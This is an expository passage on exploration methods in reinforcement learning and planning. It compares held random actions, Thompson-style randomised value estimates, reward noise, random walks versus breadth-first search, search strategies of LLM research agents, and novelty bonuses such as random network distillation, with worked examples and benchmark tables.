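| With held random actions | 17.77 | 40.16 | 0.077 |
| With a novelty bonus | 11.14 | 42.17 | 0.151 |
| With bootstrapped value estimates | 16.62 | 37.69 | 0.096 |

The novelty bonus, extra reward for unfamiliar states, often did better on the games where exploration is hardest but much worse on many of the others. Holding actions improved scores on the hard games with little loss elsewhere. The gain over ordinary ε-greedy was smaller with a second agent, Rainbow, where the human gap fell from 0.143 to 0.130 and the median score rose from 2.26 to 2.30.

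Holding an action is useful only if the action has much the same effect from one state to the next. In a version of Deep Sea where the same action always moves the agent right, an agent that explores only by holding actions reaches the chest at least once in 64 episodes on average for $N = 20$, compared with once in a million for independent random actions. Dabney and colleagues used this version for their main result. When the effect of each action varies from cell to cell, as in the original task, they expect held actions to do much worse than ordinary ε-greedy. They also expect problems in mazes where the path turns every few steps, and in grids where many obstacles end the episode.

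### Randomised value estimates

An agent can explore persistently without repeating an action if it randomises its estimates of what actions are worth. *Thompson sampling* does this for problems such as choosing between slot machines, where actions have no delayed consequences. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible payoffs of each machine, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest draw.

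Suppose machine A is known to win half the time, while machine B could have any winning probability between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The agent's draw for B exceeds 0.5 half the time, so at first it is equally likely to play either machine. If B loses ten times in a row, the chance of a draw above 0.5 falls to 1 in 2,048, and the agent almost stops playing it. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 would keep playing B in 5% of rounds because it chooses its random actions without using past results.

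To use the same idea in reinforcement learning, the agent draws a complete set of action values before each episode, then takes the action with the highest drawn value at each step until the episode ends. In Osband and colleagues' version of Deep Sea, the agent knows that the chest is equally likely to hold treasure worth +1 or a bomb worth −1. It doesn't know which action moves it right in a given cell until it has tried one there.

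In half of the episodes, on average, the agent draws values in which the chest holds treasure. It then moves right in every diagonal cell where it knows how, because the small penalties add up to only 0.01. In a new cell, it has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it can't reach the chest in that episode, but it now knows the right action for that cell. The agent therefore learns the right action in at least one more diagonal cell in each treasure episode, and needs at most $N$ such episodes. Since only half of all episodes are treasure episodes, it learns the best policy within $2N$ episodes on average, or 40 for $N = 20$.

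If the agent instead makes a new draw at every step, it has a one-half chance at each diagonal cell of assuming a bomb and turning left. Even when it knows every action on the route, it reaches the chest with probability $2^{-20}$, about once in a million episodes. The draws come from the same distribution in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to keeping one draw for the whole episode. Osband and colleagues identify this flaw in a 1998 algorithm that sampled a new value function at every step.

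The optimistic agent, which always assumes there is treasure, needs only half as many episodes. But this optimism is hard to compute for large problems, while there are ways to approximate a random draw with little computation.

*Randomised least-squares value iteration* is one of them. Before each episode, the agent takes all the transitions it has stored, adds random noise to their rewards, and fits its value estimates to the altered data. With a separate estimate for each state and action, and ignoring any prior assumptions, the calculation is

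$$Q_{h+1}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r_i + z_i + \max_{a'} Q_h(s'_i,a')\Big]$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ times the agent has tried $a$ in $s$, $z_i$ is the noise for the $i$-th try, and $h$ is the number of steps the estimate looks ahead. The agent repeats the calculation to look further ahead and then follows the resulting values for the whole episode.

The noise is large only where the agent has little data. If each $z_i$ has a standard deviation of 1, the average noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one try but only 0.1 after 100. An action the agent has hardly tried will therefore look very good in some episodes. The $\max$ term carries this optimism back to earlier states, so actions that lead towards the rarely tried action also look better, even if the agent has taken them thousands of times. Osband and colleagues use the term *deep exploration* for this behavior,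 in which the agent takes several steps from which it learns nothing to reach a state where it can learn something.

This works only if the agent uses the same $z_i$ each time it repeats the calculation. If it drew fresh noise each time, high and low values would partly cancel along a long route, as independent random steps do.

For linear regression with Gaussian noise, fitting to noisy data in this way produces an exact draw from the correct Bayesian distribution. For a multi-step task, the draw is only approximate. Osband and colleagues still prove a bound for an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state and action. Its expected total loss compared with the best policy grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, so the expected average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

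The agent can also get randomness from the *bootstrap*. It draws a new dataset from its stored transitions, in which some appear several times and others not at all, and fits its values to that dataset. *Bootstrapped Q-networks*, which Osband, Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2016, avoid refitting before every episode. The agent trains several value estimates in parallel, picks one at random at the start of each episode, and acts on it until the episode ends.

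Resampling alone cannot help before the first success, since a resampled set of zero rewards still contains only zeros. The estimates must differ for another reason, such as random starting values. Randomised least-squares value iteration deals with this by also drawing random prior values, which determine the estimates for actions the agent has never tried.

The large advantage in Deep Sea does not carry over to typical tasks. In the Atari comparison above, bootstrapped value estimates raised R2D2's median score by only 1%, and held random actions did better on all three measures. Many Atari games have frequent rewards and don't need deep exploration, so this comparison is weak evidence about the hardest tasks.

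### Random noise in the rewards

In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler way to randomise what an agent learns. They add zero-mean Gaussian noise to every reward and reduce it to zero as training proceeds. When nearly all rewards are zero, the noise keeps changing the direction in which the agent adjusts its policy, so the agent is less likely to settle on one behaviour. Unlike randomised least-squares value iteration, the method doesn't redraw all values for each episode, and it needs only a small change to an existing algorithm.

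Ma and colleagues added the noise to SAC and PPO, two standard algorithms whose policies already choose actions at random. The table gives average returns on four simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards. The last column is for ExploRS, a more complex method that combines learned shaping rewards with an exploration bonus.

| Task | SAC | SAC with noise | PPO | PPO with noise | ExploRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
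| Pick up an object | 11.0 | 48.5 | 0.4 | 45.4 | 52.1 |
| Turn a block by hand | 0.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| Turn an egg by hand | 0.6 | 74.2 | 0.9 | 79.3 | 83.4 |
| Turn a pen by hand | 0.0 | 44.4 | 0.1 | 47.0 | 54.2 |

Adding noise to the rewards turned near-total failure into success on the three hand tasks, with final returns fairly close to those of ExploRS. But agents with noisy rewards often needed more training steps than agents with exploration bonuses. The experiments used only five random seeds per method, though the differences from plain SAC and PPO are very large.

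The noise also helped with a deceptive reward. In a version of Mountain Car that penalizes the agent for using force, plain SAC learned to apply no force at all, while the version with noise explored more widely and found the goal.

Ma and colleagues prove that reward noise makes an agent's trajectories more varied, but this doesn't necessarily help the agent reach the reward sooner. The noise contains no information about where the agent has been or where a reward might be. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the method struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or tasks are very long, and suggest combining it with methods that direct exploration.

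## Choosing between greedy and random exploration

While neighbouring choices keep improving the score, following them is usually the way to explore that takes the least computation. The decision is harder once scores stop improving. A planner can then check nearby states systematically, as enforced hill-climbing does, or sample paths at random. The two approaches differ in how many steps they take to reach the first success, how much memory they use, which states they cover, how good their solutions are and how predictable the amount of computation is.

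### The cost of leaving an uninformative region

Platnick and colleagues derived the average number of states that a planner generates and checks under each approach. Suppose the nearest escape state is $d$ moves from the start. Let $S_{<d}$ be the set of states fewer than $d$ moves away and $S_d$ the set exactly $d$ moves away. $S_d$ contains $g$ escape states, scattered uniformly at random.

Breadth-first search has to check everything in $S_{<d}$ first. It then works through $S_d$ until it meets an escape state. It checks a given ordinary state in $S_d$ only if that state comes before all $g$ escape states, which has probability $1/(g+1)$. There are $|S_d| - g$ ordinary states, so on average it checks $(|S_d|-g)/(g+1)$ of them, plus the escape state itself. The total is

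$$|S_{<d}| + \frac{|S_d| - g}{g+1} + 1 = |S_{<d}| + \frac{|S_d|+1}{g+1}$$

For restarting random walks of at most $\ell$ moves, each with success probability $p$, the average cost is at most

$$\frac{\ell}{p} + 1$$

which is the bound from the previous section plus one check of the starting state.

Suppose every state in a tree has four successors and the escape states are six moves away. The tree has 1,365 states at depths zero to five and 4,096 at depth six. A six-move walk ends at a random state at depth six, so $p = g/4096$.

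| Escape states at depth six | Breadth-first search | Six-move random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,414 | 24,577 |
| 4 | 2,184 | 6,145 |
| 16 | 1,606 | 1,537 |
| 64 | 1,428 | 385 |
| 256 | 1,381 | 97 |

Random walks take less work than breadth-first search once there are 16 escape states. Adding more escape states reduces the work of random walks proportionally but hardly helps breadth-first search, which must examine at least 1,366 states to succeed.

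The planner doesn't usually know $d$, and walks that are too long waste moves. With twelve-move walks, the crossing point rises from 16 escape states to about 33. A real planning problem may also have escape states deeper than $d$, which longer walks can reach but which don't help breadth-first search.

For trees where every walk reaches depth $d$, Platnick and colleagues prove that walks need no more search effort on average when $g \geq \ell\,|S_d|/|S_{<d}|$. With $b$ successors per state, this threshold is roughly $\ell(b-1)$, or 18 in the example, slightly above the true crossing point. The required number of escape states grows only in proportion to the walk length, while the total number of states grows exponentially. At depth ten, about 30 escape states among more than a million are enough.

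When the only escape states are one move away, breadth-first search checks fewer states on average than random walks, unless every successor is an escape state. With 100 successors and one escape state, breadth-first search checks an average of 51.5 states, including the start. One-move random walks check an average of 101, because they can pick the same successor more than once.

The number of states generated varies around these averages. With one escape state, breadth-first search generates at most 5,461 states, while the walks have no upper limit and generate more than 73,000 in one search in twenty. With 64 escape states, the variation matters little because the walks exceed breadth-first search's minimum of 1,366 states only about 3% of the time.

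The two methods also cover different parts of the tree. After 1,365 states, breadth-first search has covered every state above depth six and none at depth six. With about the same effort, 227 walks cover on average a third of the states above depth six and 221 states at depth six. Breadth-first search always returns a shortest path to an escape state, while a long walk may include detours.

### Repeated states and memory

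In the tree, every sequence of moves leads to a different state. On an open grid the agent also has four moves at each step, but many sequences lead to the same cell, and only 85 cells lie within six moves of the start. Breadth-first search discards repeats, so it generates at most 85 states.

Restarting walks don't get this benefit. If the only escape state is the cell six moves north, only one of the 4,096 six-move sequences reaches it, and six-move walks still generate 24,577 states on average before finding it. Even for the cell three moves north and three east, which 20 sequences reach, the average is about 1,230.

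Breadth-first search has to store the states it has generated so that it can recognise repeats. In the four-successor tree, searching to depth 12 may mean storing about 22 million states, while a twelve-move walk stores only the 13 states on its path. The walks also avoid the time spent maintaining lists, but this saves little in planning, where calculating the heuristic takes most of the time.

### Results on planning benchmarks

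Platnick and colleagues compared the methods inside enforced hill-climbing, using the FF heuristic. They gave the planner ten minutes and 3.5 GB of memory per problem and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows how many problems each method solved, and the second column gives the total number of problems.

| Type of domain and benchmark set | Problems | Breadth-first search | Walks of length 10 | Walks of length 50 | Walks of Luby lengths |
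|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits always close, easier set | 180 | 180.0 | 180.0 | 180.0 | 180.0 |
| Exits always close, harder set | 153 | 103.6 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Exits can be far, easier set | 240 | 219.6 | 196.0 | 223.0 | 222.6 |
| Exits can be far, harder set | 220 | 97.2 | 80.2 | 101.4 | 107.8 |
| Unrecognised dead ends, easier set | 90 | 41.6 | 24.2 | 25.0 | 35.8 |
| Unrecognised dead ends, harder set | 90 | 25.0 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 21.6 |

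Breadth-first search solved a few more of the harder problems when escape states were always close. This fits the theory, since a shallow region has few states to search before the first escape state.

When exits could be far, random walks with Luby lengths solved 10.6 more of the harder problems than breadth-first search. But this gain came entirely from two versions of Pipesworld, a domain about moving liquids through pipelines, where the walks solved 55.2 problems and breadth-first search solved 36.2. On the other six domains, the walks solved 52.6 problems and breadth-first search solved 61.0. Most of that loss was in Driverlog, a delivery domain, where the walks solved 2.2 problems compared with 8.8 for breadth-first search. So random walks can help a lot in some domains, but a large exit distance alone is a poor reason to choose them.

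Random walks did worst in the domains with unrecognised dead ends. On the harder set, increasing the walk length from 10 to 50 reduced the number solved from 17.8 to 14.2. This fits the suggestion that nearer exits are less likely to lead to dead ends. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only three such domains, and in one of them, Freecell, the Luby walks and breadth-first search solved the same number of the harder problems.

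No method ran out of memory on any problem, so these totals don't reflect the main advantage of random walks. Leaving out the domains with unrecognised dead ends, Platnick and colleagues found that random walks clearly solved more problems for a given amount of memory.

### Greedy and broad search in research agents

Agents built on language models face a similar choice when they try to improve a program by editing it. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six such agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a classifier fairer or defending it against poisoned training data. Each agent started with working code and proposed a change in each of 100 steps. The benchmark ran each changed program and returned a validation score. At the end, it took the program with the best validation score and tested it on data the agent could not access.

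All six agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, so differences should come mainly from how they chose what to try next. Each agent attempted every task three times. The score is the improvement on the original program as a fraction of the metric's full range, so raising accuracy from 45% to 73% counts as 0.28. The last row of the table covers a seventh agent, which Zou and colleagues built after seeing the first results.

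| Agent | How it searches | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search with a journal of past experiments | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best program and repairs broken ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution of several populations of programs | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | A separate chain of edits for each idea | 0.132 |
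| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |
| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy hill-climbing, then several branches | 0.208 |

Autoresearch searches greedily, keeping a change only if the validation score improves. It nearly matched the most elaborate agent in the comparison. Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search does well when small edits often bring gains, while broader search does well when gains are rare.

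AdaptiveSearch was built to test this. It begins exactly like Autoresearch and tracks its best validation improvement so far. If that has risen by no more than 0.025 over the last 50 steps (an average of 0.0005 per step), the agent switches permanently to a broader search. It starts up to three branches from its best programs and works on them in turn. The first idea in each branch must use a different mechanism from the others, so changing a few settings isn't enough.

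Greedy hill-climbing's mean score of 0.208 is encouraging, but its lead of 0.015 over The AI Scientist v2 is small compared with the variation between runs. On one continual-learning task, the three runs of The AI Scientist v2 had a mean of 0.349 and a standard deviation of 0.339. That task's standard error alone could shift the agent's 18-task mean by 0.011. The standard deviation across tasks is also large, about 0.24 for both agents, though much of that reflects how different the tasks are. Three tasks use a different scale because their metrics have no natural worst value. Without them, both agents average about 0.16, so the near-tie doesn't depend on how those tasks are scaled.

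Besides switching, AdaptiveSearch tracks how far each branch has moved from the original program, and in how many directions, during its second phase. If a branch stalls, it changes its instructions to the language model. One of the thresholds for detecting a stall uses distances recorded in the earlier 324 runs on the same tasks. The other agents didn't have this information, and the comparison can't separate its effect from the effect of switching.

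Zou and colleagues also divided the tasks into nine where gains were frequent and nine where they were rare. Autoresearch came first on the frequent-gain tasks with 0.349 but sixth of seven on the rare-gain tasks with 0.035. AdaptiveSearch scored 0.345 and 0.071, respectively. However, they divided the tasks after the experiment, based on the improvements that the six original agents had achieved. A task could therefore count as a frequent-gain task partly because Autoresearch did well on it.

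The comparison depends on how the two tasks closest to the line between frequent and rare gains are classified. Training a classifier under a privacy limit counts as a task with frequent gains. Autoresearch improved by 0.054 on it, and no other agent improved by more than 0.006. Recognising digits with misleading colours counts as a task with rare gains. Autoresearch improved by 0.067 on it, and The AI Scientist v2 by 0.245. If the two tasks swapped categories, the lead of The AI Scientist v2 over Autoresearch on tasks with rare gains would shrink from 0.032 to 0.007. The explanation is still plausible, but this division provides little support for it.

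### Does a more diverse search do better?

Zou and colleagues found no significant correlation between the variety of programs an agent tried, which is roughly like state coverage, and its final improvement. They first grouped each run's programs by similarity and divided the number of groups by the number of valid steps. This measure had almost no correlation with final improvement ($\rho = 0.012$, $p = 0.82$). The average distance of the programs from their common centre also had no significant correlation with it ($\rho = 0.094$, $p = 0.09$).

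Runs that moved further from the original program did slightly better ($\rho = 0.115$, $p = 0.04$), as did runs that concentrated on fewer directions ($\rho = -0.140$ between the number of directions and improvement, $p = 0.01$). Both correlations are weak, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for testing twelve measures. The correlation with distance also falls below 0.05 when each of the two groups of tasks is analyzed separately. An early first improvement was a better sign of success ($\rho = -0.291$ between the step at which it occurred and the final result).

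By contrast, the earlier paper *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that more diverse search went with larger improvements on several tasks. It used an eight-task version of the benchmark and the same distance-from-centre measure. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), Audran-Reiss and colleagues also found in 2025 that the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance on MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions. The 2026 analysis pools runs from tasks with very different typical improvements, which could hide a relationship within individual tasks. None of these correlations shows that making an agent's search more diverse would improve its results.

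### Can exploitation alone produce exploration?

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that an agent trained only to maximise reward can learn to explore without any bonus or added randomness, which would let a designer avoid choosing between greedy and random exploration. They propose three conditions: the agent meets the same task repeatedly, it remembers earlier attempts, and its training gives it credit for rewards in later episodes.

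Two slot machines illustrate the reasoning. Machine A pays one point half the time. Machine B pays one point either every time or never, with equal probability. In a single round, each machine earns half a point on average. Over 30 rounds, playing A throughout earns 15 points on average. Trying B first earns 30 points if it pays and 14.5 if it doesn't, because the agent can switch to A. That averages 22.25 points. An agent that maximises its total reward will therefore try B first for the sake of later rewards.

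Rentschler and Roberts trained a three-billion-parameter language model to estimate action values from a record of its past actions and rewards. The model played three-armed slot machines whose payoffs stayed the same for an average of 30 episodes, and it always chose the action with the highest estimate. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. Its score fell to 0.04 when the payoffs changed after every episode, and to −0.05 when its memory held only 32 tokens (units of text).

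Results were similar in a small gridworld with holes. The score was 0.67 with long memory and repeated tasks, −0.05 when each episode had a new grid, and 0.05 with a memory of 128 tokens. These tests give good support for the first two conditions.

The results for the third condition were less clear. When Rentschler and Roberts trained the agent to value only rewards within the current episode, its score hardly changed on the slot machines but dropped from 0.67 to 0.41 in the gridworld. They suggest that the network's estimates vary with the details of its recorded history in a way that resembles Thompson sampling. The agent's choices varied at first and became more consistent with experience, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

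However, the agent also relied on random actions to discover rewards. All its training data came from uniformly random actions, and random episodes filled its memory before each test. In a task like the 20-step Deep Sea, such data would almost never include a success. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn an exploration strategy from data that already contain enough rewards, but not how to get such data when rewards are sparse. Even in the small gridworld, the trained agent sometimes never found the goal or kept walking into walls.

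There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on greedy choice. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) study an algorithm that always picks the option with the highest estimated immediate reward. Suppose one slot machine pays 60% of the time and another 40%, and the algorithm starts by playing each once. With probability 0.16, the better machine loses and the worse one wins. The better machine's average is then 0, while the worse machine's average stays above 0 because of its first win, so the algorithm never plays the better machine again.

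Greedy choice would succeed if the algorithm used the fact that the two winning probabilities add up to 1. Playing the worse machine repeatedly would show that it pays 40% of the time, so the other must pay 60%. Slivkins and colleagues generalize this to finite sets of possible reward functions, proving that the greedy algorithm reliably succeeds exactly when learning the true average reward of any inferior option would be enough to identify it as inferior. Otherwise, with some starting data, the algorithm has a positive chance of staying with an inferior option forever. Problems that meet the condition are easy to explore, and almost any reasonable algorithm succeeds on them.

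This doesn't contradict Rentschler and Roberts's results. Their main agent takes later rewards into account, and even the version that ignores later episodes seems to get useful variation from its network. But "exploitation" in their experiments means maximising long-term reward after extensive training on similar tasks. An agent facing a single unfamiliar task with a sparse reward still needs some other way to explore.

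### A decision table and a rule for switching

The table combines these results with the methods from the previous two sections.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes often improve the score | Greedy search | It can stall or follow a deceptive reward |
| Escape states are only one or two moves away | Breadth-first search | It is slow when states have very many successors |
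| Many paths lead to the same states | Breadth-first search | It needs enough memory to store the region |
| Escape states are deep but numerous, or memory is tight | Restarting walks with Luby lengths | The cost varies widely, and walks repeat states |
| Some dead ends look promising | Best-first search with occasional random choices from its open list | The open list can become very large |
| The agent can't return to states of its choice | Random actions held for several steps, or value estimates drawn once per episode | Held actions fail if the right action changes often |
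| The number of escape states is unknown | Breadth-first search and random walks in alternation | It costs up to twice as much as the better method |
| It is unclear how often changes will bring gains | Greedy search with a switch on stagnation | The agent uses part of its budget before switching |

Alternating between greedy and random exploration limits the extra search caused by choosing the wrong method. In the four-successor tree, a planner that generates one state with each method in turn needs at most 6,827 states on average when there is one escape state, and at most 770 when there are 64. The wrong method alone would need 24,577 and 1,428, respectively.

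For a greedy search that can measure its own progress, the switching rule in AdaptiveSearch generalises as follows:

1. **Record the best score so far** after every step, and decide how large a gain must be to count. The threshold should be larger than the random variation in the score.
2. **Set the waiting time.** Choose the lowest rate of useful gains, $p$, at which greedy search would still be worth continuing, and wait for about $3/p$ steps. If one change in ten brings a gain, 30 steps without any gain happen only about 4% of the time. The wait must also leave time for something else: with a 50-step window, AdaptiveSearch can't switch until it has used 51 of its 100 steps.
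3. **Check the direction as well as the progress.** The rule can't detect a deceptive reward, so it doesn't replace the fourth check in the diagnostic procedure.
4. **Switch when the best score has stalled** for the whole waiting time and enough budget remains. Keep the best solution, start again from several good ones, and make the first change in each branch substantially different from the others.

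## Rewarding a learning agent for novelty

When a greedy search stalls, a planner can switch to another method, but most learning agents can't return to a chosen state and search from there. Their designers can instead add an *exploration bonus*, which is extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely seen. The bonus gives the agent a signal to learn from while the task's own reward is still zero.

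### How a bonus creates a slope

With a bonus, the agent learns from the total

$$r_{\text{total}} = r + \beta\, b(s)$$

where $r$ is the task's reward, $b(s)$ is the bonus for state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the bonus. The classic *count bonus* is $b(s) = 1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited $s$. *Exploration Strategies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces this form to an algorithm that Strehl and Littman published in 2008.

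Suppose every episode starts in cell 1 of a six-cell corridor. Cell 6 holds a reward of 1, but the agent has never reached it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bonuses after some random play might look like this:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits so far | 400 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Bonus times β | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The task's reward is zero in all five cells, but the total now rises with each step to the right. As the agent visits the right-hand cells more often, their bonuses shrink, and the total then rises towards less-visited cells further along. In a corridor of 100 cells, an agent that always steps to the neighbour with fewer visits reaches the far end in 99 moves, while a random walk takes 9,801 on average.

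The square root comes from the standard error of an average, which is at most $0.5/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ independent rewards between 0 and 1. Adding $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the observed average therefore gives a value that the true average rarely exceeds. Suppose the agent has tried action A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and action B four times, with an average of 0.4. With the bonus, their scores are 0.7 and 0.9, so the agent tries B. More tries may show that B is better than A. If B's average stays at 0.4, its score drops below 0.7 once the agent has tried it 12 times in total, and the agent goes back to A.

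*MIMEx* (2023) calls this "optimism in the face of uncertainty" the key principle behind exploration bonuses. The same reasoning helped the diver in Deep Sea who assumed there was treasure until she had looked. In a task with many steps, the learning rule carries the bonus back to earlier states, so the agent will cross familiar cells to reach unfamiliar ones.

### Counting states that never repeat

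Counts help little when the agent observes images, because it may never see exactly the same image twice. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this in 2016 by deriving a *pseudo-count* from a density model, which assigns a probability to each observation and is updated as the agent plays.

Let $\rho$ be the model's probability for an observation, and $\rho'$ its probability after seeing that observation once more. If the model were simply counting, with $\hat N$ occurrences among $\hat n$ observations, these would be

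$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

A large jump in probability means that the observation was new to the model.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example with four possible observations, in which the model adds one to every count before converting the counts to probabilities. Suppose there have been six observations, five of them the same. The common observation has a probability of 6/10, which would rise to 7/11 after one more occurrence, giving a pseudo-count of 6 and a bonus of 0.41. For an observation that has never occurred, the probability would rise from 1/10 to 2/11, giving a pseudo-count of 1 and a bonus of 1.

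Here the pseudo-count is always one more than the true count, so it is no more useful than the true count. It is more useful for images, because seeing one image also raises the model's probability for similar ones. A new image that closely resembles many old ones can then have a high pseudo-count, so the agent receives only a small bonus for it.

Tang and colleagues used a simpler method in 2017. They converted each image to a short code, designed so that similar images often share a code, and counted how often each code appeared.

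### Prediction error and the noisy TV

A bonus can also measure how badly the agent predicts what happens next. The agent trains a *dynamics model* that takes the current state and action and predicts features $\phi(s')$ of the next state. If the prediction is $\hat\phi(s,a)$, the bonus is

$$b = \|\hat\phi(s,a) - \phi(s')\|^2$$

Where the agent has a lot of experience, predictions are usually good and the bonus is small.

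Rewarding prediction error fails when the next state is unpredictable. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the agent trains. An agent watching a screen of such pixels earns a bonus forever, while the bonus in an ordinary corridor fades to nothing. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*, and it also explains why the curiosity agent in the 35-sector maze never found the reward once the environment randomly repeated its actions.

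The noise can also come from the way a game carries out the agent's actions. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with a dynamics-error bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the model could not predict whether an extra step would take the agent across the boundary.

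One response is to choose features that leave out irrelevant noise. Pathak and colleagues did this in 2017 by training a network to infer the agent's action from two successive states. The features it learns mostly describe things the agent's actions affect. But *Exploration Strategies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes later tests in which a noisy TV still slowed learning drastically with these features.

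Another solution is to reward *learning progress*, the rate at which prediction error falls. A random pixel gives no bonus once its error has settled at 0.25. Burda and colleagues considered such methods computationally demanding and hard to scale, though *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) continues to develop the idea. As a third option, Pathak and colleagues proposed in 2019 training five models and using their disagreement as the bonus. With enough data, all five predict 0.5 for the random pixel, so the bonus disappears.

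Count bonuses are less vulnerable, but they have a similar problem. In one environment in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, the agent can either inspect the world or keep a changing display active. Over a long enough period, the agent earns a larger count bonus from the display because its observations are more varied. Suppose an agent looks at a display 10,000 times. It earns about 200 in total count bonuses if the display has one picture, and about 1,860 if the display shows 100 pictures equally often, even if the pictures contain no information about the task.

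### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues avoided random outcomes by giving the agent a prediction problem with a fixed answer. *Random network distillation* uses two neural networks. The *target network* $f$ has random weights that never change, and converts an observation $x$ to a list of numbers. The *predictor network* $\hat f$, with weights $\theta$, learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent collects. Its loss is

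$$L(\theta) = \|\hat f(x;\theta) - f(x)\|^2$$

and the same error, measured on the next observation, is the bonus.

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor learns to match it only for observations like those in its training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training the predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, then measuring its error on new images of that second digit. The error fell as the number of examples grew, much as a count bonus falls with the number of visits.

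In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, and all bonuses would vanish. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far. Bonuses can also last too long, because an agent facing a screen with a very large supply of unfamiliar pictures can keep earning them until the predictor learns to copy the target on those pictures.

The agent also estimates future bonuses separately from future task rewards. Its estimate of bonuses includes those it could earn after the character dies, so that it doesn't avoid every dangerous jump. Its estimate of task rewards stops at death, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. In the experiments, counting bonuses after death increased the number of rooms explored but had little effect on the average score.

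### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for these methods because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. The first level has 24 rooms with keys, locked doors and deadly obstacles. Burda and colleagues report that a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. Early deep reinforcement learning agents, which mostly explored with random actions, did not reliably leave the first room either.

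In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-count agent explored 15 rooms and scored 3,700 on average, with a best score of 6,600. In 2018, Burda and colleagues compared plain PPO with versions that added one of two bonuses. Most of their runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The table shows average final scores on four of the six games they tested.

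| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Venture | Private Eye | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| PPO with dynamics error | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

The bonuses made much less difference on the other two games, Gravitar and Solaris. The PPO score on Montezuma's Revenge also shows that, by 2018, an algorithm with enough experience could get well beyond the first room without a bonus.

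The best agents with random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms, and one run completed the level once, scoring 17,500. Even without task reward, the agents consistently found more than half of the rooms. But results varied a lot between runs, because a chance decision such as which way to leave the first room could affect the rest of the run. With only three to ten runs per setting, small differences between methods are unreliable.

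The bonus helped agents decide whether to touch an object or jump over an obstacle, but not how to use their keys. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The agent must therefore leave two easier doors closed, although opening them earns an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, and the agent saved the keys it needed only rarely, by accident.

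Later results were mixed. In Dabney and colleagues' Atari comparison, the novelty bonus often helped on the hardest games but hurt performance on many others. Go-Explore, which stores promising states and returns to them, later achieved much higher scores on Montezuma's Revenge.

### An agent that watched water and flowers

Pokémon Red is a 1996 Game Boy game in which the player crosses a large map, trains a team of creatures and defeats a series of gym leaders. An agent may need thousands of button presses to earn a reward for real progress. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include a first-hand account by Peter Whidden, who built an agent for the game with a novelty bonus based on the screen:

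1. After each step, the program shrank the screen image and searched a store of earlier images for the closest match.
2. If no stored image was within a set distance, the agent earned a bonus and the program stored the new image.
3. Otherwise, the agent earned nothing.

At first the novelty bonus worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, where animated water and flowers and walking characters kept combining to produce images that counted as new.

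If three characters in a town each wander over ten separate tiles, they alone can produce 1,000 different screens, so an agent that stands still there could collect up to 1,000 bonuses. If the road to the next town produces 100 new screens, walking it earns only 100. The first town would eventually run out of new screens, but an agent that has found an easy source of reward may not look elsewhere for a long time.

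Whidden fixed this by requiring an image to differ more from earlier ones before it counted as new. The animations then changed too little of the screen to earn repeated bonuses, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

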